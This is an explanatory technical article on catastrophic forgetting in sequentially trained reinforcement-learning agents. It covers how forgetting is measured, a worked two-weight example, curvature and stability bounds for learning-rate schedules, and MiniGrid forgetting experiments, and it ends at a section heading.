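# Catastrophic forgetting in sequentially trained reinforcement-learning agents and how the learning rate governs it

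## Reinforcement learning, changing contexts and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the large loss of performance that a neural network shows in an earlier setting after it trains in a later one. It is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent that has mastered one video game and then trains only on another may end up playing the first no better than a beginner. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Smaller steps disturb old knowledge less, but the agent also learns less from each one. A low forgetting score at a low learning rate may therefore mean that the agent kept its old knowledge while learning the new material just as well, or that it hardly learned the new material at all.

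Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in network models of human memory in 1989, calling it catastrophic interference, and Roger Ratcliff found it in a range of similar networks in 1990. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes one of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments. A network learned 17 addition facts involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained on 17 facts involving the number two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after five more trials and to zero by trial 15. People who learn two overlapping lists of word pairs also forget some of the first list, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen tried several changes, including other learning rates and network sizes, but none reduced the network's forgetting satisfactorily.

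French traces the loss to the network's use of one set of weights to store everything, which also makes such networks useful because what they learn about one input carries over to others. The designer therefore faces the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which the system should maintain its performance on earlier tasks (stability) and still be able to learn later ones (plasticity). Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add scalability as a further demand, because an agent with unlimited memory could store all its data and train a separate model for every task.

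### Agents, policies and the learning rate

The usual formal description, which Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also follow, separates the agent from its environment. At each time step the agent observes a state *s* (the picture on a game screen, say) and takes an action *a* (a joystick movement). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return from time *t* is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

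$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy. An action-value function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows its policy. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

In most current agents a neural network represents the policy, the value function or both, and training changes the network's weights in many small steps:

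new weights = old weights + learning rate × update direction

The update direction comes from the latest data. A policy-gradient update makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable. A value-based update moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate, or step size, multiplies the update direction. It is typically small; Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) train robot policies with a learning rate of 0.00002 in *Simple Recipe Works*. Because many inputs share the same weights, a step that improves the output for one state also changes the output for others. This side effect, called interference, can help the agent generalize or cause it to forget.

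### Where the training data come from

On-policy data come from the current version of the agent, which acts and then uses the results in its next training step. Off-policy data come from another source, such as an earlier version of the agent or a human player. An agent that learns only from on-policy data receives no data from a setting it has left.

Replay mixes stored past experience into current training. It protects old knowledge only if the store still holds old experience, which the store often doesn't. Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023) emptied the store by default whenever the task changed in COOM, a set of tasks built on the video game Doom. A variant that kept all experience forgot almost nothing on the four-task sequences, but it used 16 times the memory and took nearly twice as long to run.

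Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further to imitate example answers. Each training step raises the probability of the example answer, however low it was before.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here usually a new policy's choice of actions from an old policy's. For a given state it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{new}\,\|\,\pi_{old}) = \sum_a \pi_{new}(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{new}(a|s)}{\pi_{old}(a|s)}$$

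and it is zero when the two policies agree. With two actions, a shift from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a divergence of about 0.37, while a shift from 99/1 to 50/50 gives about 1.61, because the new policy now often takes an action that the old one almost never took.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) uses the approximation KL ≈ ½ Σ *F*ᵢ(Δθᵢ)² for small changes in the weights. Here Δθᵢ is the change in weight *i*, and *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to that weight. Halving the learning rate therefore quarters the divergence that one step produces, but an agent that then takes twice as many steps in the same direction ends up just as far from its old policy.

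### Sequences of contexts

A context is the setting that fixes the agent's dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to new states), rewards or inputs for a stretch of training. A task is a context with its own goal. A robot whose gripper becomes slippery has entered a new context even though its task is unchanged.

Experiments differ in how contexts change. The change may be sudden, as in COOM, where the agent trains for 200,000 iterations on one Doom scenario before moving to the next, or the environment may drift a little at every step. Contexts may occur once or recur. The benchmark suite *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) cycles through six Atari games five times. When cycles repeat, every task is both past and future, so *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) does not distinguish numerically between effects on past and future tasks.

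The agent may also receive a label that identifies the context, or it may have to infer the change from its data. Labels make the problem much easier. In COOM the network has a separate output layer for each task by default, and nearly all methods did worse with a single shared one. Without a label, the same input can require different outputs in two contexts. An agent that cannot tell the contexts apart must then fail in at least one of them, whatever its learning rate. Khetarpal and colleagues describe another way to view all such changes, in which the world itself never changes and the context is a part of the state that the agent does not observe.

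When training uses a shuffled mixture of contexts, data from the first context soon correct any update that damages performance there. When training takes one context at a time, those data stop arriving and the damage goes uncorrected. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measured the difference on twenty image-recognition tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle. A network trained on shuffled data from all the tasks reached an average accuracy of 83% after one pass and 89% after five. The same kind of network, trained on the tasks in order, finished at 53% with one pass per task and only 43% with five.

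That experiment used supervised learning, where the data distribution stays fixed within each task. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour determines which states it visits, so its data change whenever its policy does, even within a single context.

### Measures of forgetting and transfer

All the common measures are calculated from a grid of scores. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the score in context *j* after training in context *i*, and let $R_{0,j}$ be the score before any training. The scores need a common scale, since one game may award thousands of points and another only a few. Tomilin and colleagues scale scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained only on that task until it stopped improving gets 1.

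Suppose two agents train in contexts A, B and C in turn, with these invented success rates. The agents are identical until the end of A, when the learning rate of one, the slow agent, drops sharply.

| Time of test | Fast agent, A | Fast agent, B | Fast agent, C | Slow agent, A | Slow agent, B | Slow agent, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
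| After A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| After C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The *drop from the best earlier score* in context *j*, after training in all *T* contexts, is

$$F_j = \max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}$$

For the fast agent in context A, this is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer this version because it includes the improvement in A during training in B, all of which later disappeared. However, the best of several noisy test results tends to be a lucky one, which inflates the apparent loss.

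*Backward transfer*, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, compares the final score in each context with the score straight after training there:

$$BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

The fast agent changes by −0.20 in A and −0.30 in B, so its backward transfer is −0.25. Some authors, including Hu and colleagues, reverse the sign and report negative backward transfer, here +0.25, so that a higher number means more forgetting. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) lists this negative form next to the drop from the best score. Pan and colleagues define forgetting by the same comparison but count any improvement as zero, so an agent whose scores only fluctuate will appear to forget a little.

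Both measures combine the effects of everything that happened after a context ended. Powers and colleagues instead isolate the effect of one later task. They take the drop in an old task's score from just before to just after the agent trains on the new task, and divide it by the best score in the run. By their measure, the fast agent's forgetting score in A was −0.125 (an improvement) for training in B and +0.375 for training in C. This measure still misses any loss that occurs during a training phase and is recovered before the phase ends, a limitation that *Don't Forget the Critic* notes for its own version of the measure.

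*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier training on a later context, and the term covers two different quantities. The simpler one is the score in a context before the agent has trained there, less the untrained score:

$$FWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j} - R_{0,j}\right)$$

The fast agent scores (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. The other quantity, which COOM uses, concerns the speed of learning. It takes the area under the agent's learning curve in context *j*, $AUC_j$, and compares it with the area $AUC_j^b$ for an agent that learns the task from scratch:

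$$FT_j = \frac{AUC_j - AUC_j^b}{1 - AUC_j^b}$$

The learning-curve version is more useful for studying the learning rate, because an agent that adapts slowly gets a low score on it. The first version is measured before training in the new context begins, so it cannot detect slow learning there.

*Relearning time* measures how much of the old knowledge a network has lost. French credits Hetherington and Seidenberg with bringing it to neural networks from Hermann Ebbinghaus's studies of human memory. Researchers retrain the network on the old material and count the steps. If the first round took 1,000 steps and the second takes 200, the saving is 80%. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases of more severe loss. French also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40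 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They adjusted back to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to 8, which suggests that little of the first learning remained.

### Forgetting beside new learning

The slow agent in the example forgets much less than the fast agent by every measure. Its backward transfer is −0.015, against −0.25 for the fast agent. An agent with a learning rate of zero would not forget at all. But the slow agent's final average is 0.36, against 0.63 for the fast agent, and in context B the fast agent still does far better after forgetting (0.60) than the slow agent ever did (0.25). Only someone who cares mainly about context A would choose the slow agent.

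Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with *intransigence*, the failure to learn the new task. They measure it by taking the score of a reference model that had all the data at once and subtracting the score the agent reached when it trained on the task in sequence. If the reference model scores 0.90 in B, the fast agent's intransigence there is 0 and the slow agent's is 0.65. A stricter test would train the slow agent in B until it also reached 0.90, and then compare the two agents in A. Any advantage the slow agent still had in A would show that it retained more after learning B equally well.

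Published results show the same pattern as the invented ones. Tomilin and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Averaged over their task sequences, forgetting was 0.00 with EWC and 0.53 with plain continued training. Forward transfer, measured from learning curves, was −0.43 with EWC and +0.17 with plain continued training, so the EWC agent learned new tasks much more slowly than an agent starting from scratch. Weakening the penalty brought back forgetting without noticeably improving how well the agent learned new tasks. PackNet, which freezes the most relevant weights after each task and leaves the rest free to change, avoided this trade-off, with forgetting of 0.01 and forward transfer of +0.13, but it has to be told which task the agent is facing.

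On one set of robot tasks, Hu and colleagues found negative backward transfer of 0.1 percentage points for EWC and 1.0 for plain sequential training, a difference within the margin of error. The average success rate rose by 26.9 points under EWC and by 37.6 under plain training. The forgetting scores alone would give a reader no reason to prefer plain training, even though it raised the success rate more.

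The rotated digits allow a similar check. The network's backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass per task and −0.40 with five. Adding these losses back to the final averages gives an average accuracy right after training on each task of about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. Much of the difference in forgetting therefore corresponds to a difference in how much the networks had learned. The one-pass network still had the higher final average, 53% against 43%, so learning each task less thoroughly gave better overall accuracy on this sequence.

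## A worked example: two contexts that share weights

A value learner with only two weights already shows forgetting, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. This agent has no actions to choose. It sees a context, predicts the reward that will follow and then corrects its prediction. It describes each context *x* by two numbers, called features, and its value estimate is their weighted sum:

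$$v(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Context A has features (1, 0) and always gives a reward of 1. Context B has features (0.6, 0.8) and always gives a reward of −1. After each reward *r*, the agent changes its weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + a\,(r - v(x))\,x$$

Here *a* is the learning rate and *r* − *v*(*x*) is the prediction error. Both feature vectors have length 1, so each step removes a fraction *a* of the error in the current context.

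The weights (1, −2) solve both contexts, since they give A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The agent therefore has enough capacity for both contexts, and the two do not conflict. If it forgets A, it does so because it trains on one context at a time.

### Training in B after A

Suppose the weights start at (0, 0) and the agent trains in A until its error is zero. A's second feature is zero, so only the first weight changes, and the weights end at (1, 0). The agent has never seen B, but it already gives B a value of 0.6 because B also uses the first weight. B's reward is −1, so the agent starts there with an error of −1.6.

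Every step in B moves the weights along the direction (0.6, 0.8). At a learning rate of 0.5, the first step takes them to (0.52, −0.64). B's value falls from 0.6 to −0.2, as it should, but A's value also falls, from 1 to 0.52. After *n* steps a fraction (1 − *a*)ⁿ of B's initial error remains, which gives

$$v_B = 0.6 - 1.6\left(1-(1-a)^n\right)$$

$$v_A = 1 - 0.96\left(1-(1-a)^n\right)$$

The 0.96 is B's initial error (1.6) times the overlap between the two feature vectors (their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6).

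| Steps in B | *a* = 0.5, value of A | *a* = 0.5, value of B | *a* = 0.05, value of A | *a* = 0.05, value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.60 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 54 | 0.04 | −1.00 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

After four steps, the slow agent's value for A is 0.82 and the fast agent's is 0.10, but the slow agent still predicts a positive reward in B, where every reward is negative. It needs about 54 steps to learn B as well as the fast agent did in four, and by then its value for A has also fallen to 0.10.

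This follows from the two formulas. Each fall of 1 in B's value lowers A's value by 0.6, whatever the learning rate, because the learning rate cancels out of that ratio. The learning rate determines how far the weights move in a given number of steps, and the overlap between the features determines how much of A the agent loses per unit of learning in B. If B's features were (0, 1), the overlap would be zero and the agent would forget nothing at any learning rate. With B's original features, it would also forget nothing if it held the first weight fixed after A, since it could then reach (1, −2) by moving only the second weight. A single learning rate cannot do this because it scales the movement of both weights equally.

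In one step, A's value falls by 0.6 times the learning rate times the size of B's current error. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a similar relation for fine-tuning, a bound on forgetting per step that grows with the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. The method based on this bound lowers the learning rate while the loss is large and raises it as training converges. In the two-weight example, such a schedule would spread A's decline more evenly over the steps, but the total decline would be the same once B's value reached the same level.

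### Returning to each context

If the agent trains in B until the error there is zero, the weights end at (0.04, −1.28) and A's value is only 0.04. The agent has lost almost all its performance in A, yet its weights are closer to the joint solution (1, −2) than before, at a distance of 1.2 instead of 2. When it returns to A and trains fully again, the weights move to (1, −1.28). B's value is then −0.42, compared with +0.60 after the first period in A.

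With further alternation, the error in A at the end of each period in B falls from 0.96 to 0.35, then 0.12 and 0.04. Each full cycle multiplies this error by 0.36, the square of the overlap, and the squared error by about 0.13.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, treat the general linear case, with any number of weights and many examples per task. They assume that one set of weights solves every task and that the learner trains on each task to convergence. Gradient descent then ends at the current task's solution nearest to the starting weights. This projects the weights onto the task's set of solutions, which is a line in the two-weight example. The projection never increases the distance to a joint solution, and how much the distance shrinks depends on the angle between the tasks. A and B are about 53 degrees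 apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.6, so each full period of training after the first multiplies the distance by 0.6.

Evron and colleagues prove that a learner trained once on each of two tasks forgets nothing, whatever the target values, only if every angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. Intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one cycle. After many cycles, nearly parallel tasks cause the most, because each projection brings the weights only slightly closer to the joint solution. If the learner sees each of many tasks only once, some sequences make it forget almost everything. If it instead cycles through *T* tasks for *k* training periods in total, its average squared error on them is at most *T*²/√*k* when the data and the joint solution have a suitable scale, so the error falls towards zero as *k* grows.

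These formulas contain no learning rate because the learner always trains to convergence. With shorter training, the learning rate matters again. In the two-weight example, *N* steps in one context at learning rate *a* have exactly the same effect as one step at rate 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴺ. Four steps at 0.5 equal one step at 0.94, and four steps at 0.05 equal one at 0.19. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) shows more generally that fitting an entire linear task corresponds to one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient steps on randomly chosen data) with a particular step size.

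The equivalence lets us compare learning rates over many visits. Suppose the agent alternates between four steps in A and four in B. In the long run, each cycle multiplies the remaining error by about 0.43 at a learning rate of 0.5 and by about 0.92 at 0.05. The agent forgets less at each switch with the lower rate, but it needs about 28 cycles to cut its error tenfold, compared with about three at the higher rate. A higher learning rate can therefore cause more forgetting at every switch and still let the agent learn both contexts sooner, provided the contexts recur and one set of weights solves both.

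With many tasks in random order, incomplete training on each one can look more attractive. In *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) limit the learner to *N* steps per task at learning rate γ. *N* and γ affect their bound on the expected loss only through (1 − γ*R*²)ᴺ, where *R* is the largest scale of the data. This is the same quantity as (1 − *a*)ᴺ in the example. Their near-optimal choice for 100 training periods sets it to about 0.78, so each period removes only about 22% of the error even in the direction where learning is fastest. They also prove that a schedule with ever fewer steps per task achieves a loss of order 1/*k* after *k* periods, the best rate that any method can guarantee.

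A later result weakens the case for stopping early. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) proves that expected forgetting also falls as 1/*k* when the learner fits each randomly chosen linear task completely. The earlier advantage of incomplete training therefore came at least partly from the limits of earlier proofs about full training, rather than from a difference in how fast the two approaches forget.

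### When the agent cannot tell the contexts apart

Now suppose that A and B look identical to the agent. Both have the feature 1, but A still gives a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1. The agent has a single value estimate *v* for both. It spends *N* steps in A, then *N* in B, and so on, updating after every reward by

$$v \leftarrow v + a\,(r-v)$$

After enough alternations the estimate settles into a regular swing. Let it end each period in A at *V* and each period in B at −*V*. At the start of a period in A, the error is 1 + *V*, and after *N* steps a fraction *q* = (1 − *a*)ᴺ of that error remains. Hence

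$$V = 1 - q(1+V), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

For periods of 50 steps, *V* is 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.025 at 0.001.

The fast agent forgets 1.98 and the slow agent 0.05, where forgetting is the drop in the estimate of A's value from the end of one period in A to the end of the next period in B. Here the lower learning rate reduces forgetting only by preventing learning. The slow agent's estimate stays near zero, the average of the two rewards, so it is wrong by about 1 at every step. The fast agent is wrong by almost 2 just after each switch, but by less than 0.1 from the 30th reward onwards. Its mean squared error over a whole period is about 0.42, against 1.00 for the slow agent. More steps in B, as in the earlier comparison, would move the slow agent's estimate towards −1 and away from A's value by the same amount.

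The learning rate also determines how long past rewards influence the estimate. Writing out the updates one after another gives

$$v_n = (1-a)^n v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a(1-a)^{n-i}r_i$$

A reward that arrived *k* steps ago therefore has a weight of *a*(1 − *a*)ᵏ. After 1/*a* steps, that weight falls to about 37% of its initial size, so 1/*a* is a natural measure of the agent's memory length. It is 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps at 0.001. A period of 50 steps lasts five memory lengths for the fast agent, long enough for the old context to fade. For the slow agent, it is a twentieth of one memory length, so the estimate mixes rewards from many periods. If each period lasted 5,000 steps, the slow agent would also reach 0.99 by the end of it. The result depends on the length of the period relative to the memory length, since *q* is close to *e* to the power −*aN* when the learning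 rate is small.

With a constant learning rate, an agent's estimate tracks recent rewards. The agent could instead average all rewards equally by using a learning rate of 1/*n* at the *n*th reward. George and Powell (2006) explain that this gives the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance when the observations come from a stationary series, one whose statistical properties do not change. In the hidden-context example, however, the average approaches zero, which is wrong in both contexts. The average also responds more slowly as rewards accumulate. After 10,000 rewards, a new reward changes the estimate by only one ten-thousandth of the error, so the agent would take thousands of steps to respond even to a permanent change.

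When rewards are noisy, the agent has reason to average over more of them, because with a high learning rate its estimates follow random variation as well as real changes. The best rate depends on both. In reinforcement learning, recent data can deserve more weight even when the environment stays the same, because, as the textbook section *Temporal Differences* points out, the targets for value estimates often become more accurate as the agent learns. Tracking can also help in a fixed environment for other reasons. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, by Sutton, Koop and Silver, gives a simple problem in which a tracking agent outperforms any agent whose estimates converge, and reports the same advantage in computer Go.

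### Curvature and deep networks

In a deep network the features themselves change during training, so no fixed overlap describes the interference between two contexts. A local approximation takes its place. Let *L*ₐ be the loss in context A, *g*ₐ its slope (gradient) at the weights reached after training in A, and *H*ₐ its curvature there (the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives). If later training moves the weights by Δ*w*, then

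$$L_A(w+\Delta w) - L_A(w) \approx g_A^\top\Delta w + \tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H_A\,\Delta w$$

At an optimum for A the slope is zero, which leaves the curvature term. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this to bound forgetting:

$$L_A(w+\Delta w) - L_A(w) \lesssim \tfrac12\,\lambda_{max}\,\|\Delta w\|^2$$

Here λₘₐₓ is the largest curvature of A's loss in any direction. With a fixed number of steps and similar gradients, halving the learning rate quarters this bound, just as it quarters the KL divergence of a single step. As before, taking twice as many steps in the same direction cancels the reduction.

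The two-weight example shows how loose the bound can be. A's loss is half the squared error, so its largest curvature is 1. Full training in B moves the weights by a distance of 1.6, which gives an upper bound of 1.28 on the rise in A's loss. The actual rise is 0.46, or 36% of the bound, because the weights do not move in the direction where A's loss is most curved. *PLATE* (2026) tightens the bound by using only the curvature in directions in which updates can move the weights. In the example that curvature is 0.36, and the tighter bound equals the actual rise of 0.46.

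The direction of movement also matters in real networks. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) compares ways of adapting a medical-image segmentation network to a new dataset. Three versions that trained different parts of the network changed each trainable weight by a similar typical amount, between 0.0044 and 0.0049, but their forgetting scores were about 0, 0.27 and 0.64. Their total distances could still differ, because they trained different numbers of weights. Comparing two runs of the same version removes that difference. In the version that forgot most, cutting the initial learning rate from 0.01 to 0.008 reduced the typical change by 16% but left forgetting at 0.638. Moving a shorter distance therefore does not always reduce forgetting. This is consistent with the curvature bound, which only limits forgetting from above.

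Mirzadeh and colleagues described how a high learning rate can both increase and reduce forgetting. In later tasks, it moves the weights farther from the old solution. In the first task, however, it tends to lead training to a wider optimum, where the loss is less curved and later movement causes less forgetting. They therefore proposed starting with a high learning rate and lowering it from task to task, combined with small batches (few examples per update) and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

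They tested the combination on pairs of tasks made from handwritten digits, each task with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. Forgetting of the first task was 19.4 when neither task used the combination, 12.5 when only the second did, 4.8 when only the first did, and 1.6 when both did. How the network learned the first task mattered more than how it learned the second, so the size of later steps does not fully explain the forgetting.

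On sequences of 20 tasks, they compared the combination with ordinary training:

| Task sequence | Final accuracy, ordinary | Final accuracy, combined | Forgetting, ordinary | Forgetting, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 44.4% | 80.1% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Rotated digits | 46.3% | 70.8% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 40.4% | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Adding the forgetting to the final scores gives the average of the best accuracies on each task. For the shuffled digits, this average is about 95% with ordinary training and 89% with the combination. For the rotated digits, it is about 96% with ordinary training and 80% with the combination, and for the photographs the gap is about 2 points. The networks trained with the combination therefore learned the tasks somewhat less well, but on the shuffled digits and the photographs the improvement in retention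 was many times larger than that loss. This is evidence that a training method can do more than slow learning. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, because batch size and dropout changed with it.

The curvature bound assumes that the weights stay close enough to the old optimum for the approximation to hold, and that the agent has finished learning A, so the slope there is zero. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that fine-tuning may move the weights far enough for higher-order terms to dominate. The second assumption fails if, for example, the two-weight agent stopped learning A when A's value was only 0.5. If training in B then removes a fraction *s* of the error in B, A's loss rises by 0.39*s* + 0.30*s*², where the first term comes from the slope and the second from the curvature. For small *s* the slope term dominates,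 so halving the learning rate roughly halves the increase in A's loss instead of quartering it.

*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports the same effect in an image-recognition network. When the network had only half learned the first task, the slope accounted for 57% of the damage in one set of experiments and predicted forgetting better than the curvature did. Learning the first task properly removed the problem. Reinforcement-learning agents often leave a context before they have fully learned it, so they cannot count on the favourable factor of four.

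### Bounds for constant and decaying learning rates

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare three learning-rate schedules for a learner that trains on *T* supervised tasks in turn, with *N* steps and *n* training examples per task. The first keeps the rate constant at *c*. The second divides *c* by the step number within the current task, so the rate returns to *c* at the start of each task. The third divides *c* by the step number counted from the start of all training, so the rate keeps falling from one task to the next.

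Zheng and colleagues split the rise in an old task's expected loss into two parts. The first, empirical forgetting, is the rise in loss on the old training examples. The second comes from generalization gaps, the differences between the loss on those examples and on new data from the same task, both when the task ends and after all later training. They bound these gaps through algorithmic stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss.

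The bound on empirical forgetting assumes that, per unit of distance the weights move, the loss on each example changes by at most *L* and its gradient by at most β. The bound has two parts. The first is the accumulated agreement between the gradients of old and new tasks, weighted by the learning rate. It lowers the bound when the gradients point in similar directions and raises it when they conflict, as they do in the two-weight example. The second depends on the squared learning rates. The table gives this second part for the first of ten tasks, with 100 steps per task and in units of β*c*²*L*²/2, next to the sum of the learning rates used in the tenth task.

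| Schedule | Squared-rate part, general formula for task *i* | Squared-rate part in the example | Sum of learning rates in the tenth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | *N*(*T* − *i*) | 900 | 100*c* |
| Decay that restarts with each task | (2 − 1/*N*)(*T* − *i*) | 17.9 | 5.2*c* |
| Continuous decay | 1/(*iN*) − 1/(*TN*) | 0.009 | 0.11*c* |

Continuous decay keeps the bound small, but the last column shows that it leaves the learner about a thousandth as much total movement for the tenth task as a constant rate would with similar gradients.

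If the learner halves *c* and doubles *N* to keep total movement the same, the squared-rate term in the constant-rate formula falls by half, because it grows with *c*²*N*. The term for agreement between gradients stays about the same if the path does. Small steps can therefore have an advantage at equal learning, because they reduce overshooting and the random wandering that noisy gradients cause, but they do not remove the conflict between the tasks. The two-weight example does not show this advantage because it has no noise and moves in a straight line during each period.

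The bounds on the generalization gaps need further assumptions. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, and learning rates of at most 2/β, each gap is at most 2*cL*²*N*/*n* with a constant rate. Halving that rate and doubling the steps leaves the bound unchanged. With decay that restarts, 1 + ln *N* replaces *N*, and with continuous decay the bound no longer depends on *N* for any task after the first. For deep networks, whose losses are not convex, Zheng and colleagues bound the gaps only for the two decaying schedules, and they assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1.

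When the loss is not convex, later training can amplify the effect of one changed example. This amplification is at most (*T*/*i*) to the power *c*β if the learning rate decays continuously across tasks, and at most (*eN*) to the power *c*β(*T* − *i*) if the decay restarts at each task. For the second of ten tasks (*i* = 2, *T* = 10), with *N* = 100 steps per task and *c*β = 0.1, these limits are about 1.2 and 89. Restarting the decay therefore gives a much weaker guarantee, although the actual amplification may be far below either limit.

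Zheng and colleagues also trained an image-recognition network on ten tasks, each with ten classes of photographs from CIFAR-100. Both decaying schedules generally produced less forgetting than the constant one. Continuous decay kept forgetting near zero in every setting but gave the lowest average accuracy of the three. Lowering the initial rate or shortening the training also reduced forgetting, but did not reliably raise accuracy. They then added methods that keep new updates from conflicting with stored examples of old tasks. The strongest of these methods improved accuracy most under the constant rate. Under continuous decay, accuracy stayed low, and the method made almost no difference because the schedule prevents nearly all movement of the weights and so leaves little to correct.

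Upper bounds on forgetting can also mislead about the effect of the learning rate. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) studies learners that pass once through each task's data, where the tasks may have different optimal weights. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction, its bound contains the factor (1 − γμ)ⁿ for *n* steps at learning rate γ. A smaller learning rate makes this factor larger, which loosens the part of the bound that depends on the distance between tasks. Yet a learner with a learning rate of zero cannot forget. The bound only limits how much a learner can forget, so comparing the bounds for two learners does not show which one forgets less.

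### What the example leaves out

The two-weight agent's target is always the actual reward. For most value-based agents, the target also includes the estimated value of the next state, which depends on the same weights. Suppose training in B lowers the estimated value of a state that follows A by 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for A then falls by 0.45, although A itself has not changed. When the agent returns to A, it at first trains towards the wrong value. A low learning rate slows both the damage to such targets and their repair.

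The example also fixes the order of the data in advance. When the agent's policy shapes its data, a value estimate that has fallen too low may lead the agent to avoid the actions that would correct it. Forgetting can then persist even while the agent stays in the same environment. The formulas above cannot describe this, because in them the error in a context always shrinks as soon as training there resumes.

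## Small control tasks: forgetting, relearning and the choice of optimizer

Small simulated worlds let researchers study forgetting in agents that choose their own actions, unlike the agent in the worked example, which could not act. These worlds also run fast enough that researchers can repeat the same switch between contexts many times.

Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In SimpleCrossing the agent must find the gap in a wall to reach a goal, while Empty has no such wall. They trained the agent in SimpleCrossing until it solved 80% of its test runs, then in Empty until its success rate in SimpleCrossing fell to 10% or less, and kept repeating the cycle.

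The agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that collects a batch of experience with the current policy and takes many gradient steps on it before collecting the next. Its objective removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its value when the batch was collected. This limits the change per batch but not the total change over many batches, so the policy can still drift far from one that once worked.

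In all ten runs the agent forgot SimpleCrossing during each period in Empty and relearned it afterwards. In six runs the agent took longer to forget as the cycles went on, much as people forget more slowly after repeated study. In the other four, forgetting and relearning recurred at regular intervals. The agent did not forget faster over time or lose the ability to relearn in any run.

The slowing resembles the two-weight example, in which each return to a context left the weights closer to a solution for both contexts. Forgetting may also slow simply because an agent that already solves Empty has little left to learn there, so its updates may be small and take longer to damage the old skill. Speckmann and Eimer's results fit either explanation, because they did not vary the learning rate and they ended each period in Empty according to how much the agent had forgotten, not how much it had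 learned.

They also tried two flashcard schedules on 15 MiniGrid tasks. The Leitner system moves a task up one of five stages each time the agent solves it and back to the first stage when the agent fails. SuperMemo brings back badly solved tasks sooner. Neither clearly beat a scheduler that picks tasks by the agent's value-prediction error, and even random choice came close.

A likely reason is that tasks help each other unequally. Training on Unlock helped the agent remember DoorKey more than training on DoorKey helped it remember Unlock. Training on GoToDoor somewhat improved performance on GoToObject, but training on GoToObject did little to improve performance on GoToDoor. A schedule based on each task separately doesn't account for these effects.

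### More gradient steps from the same data

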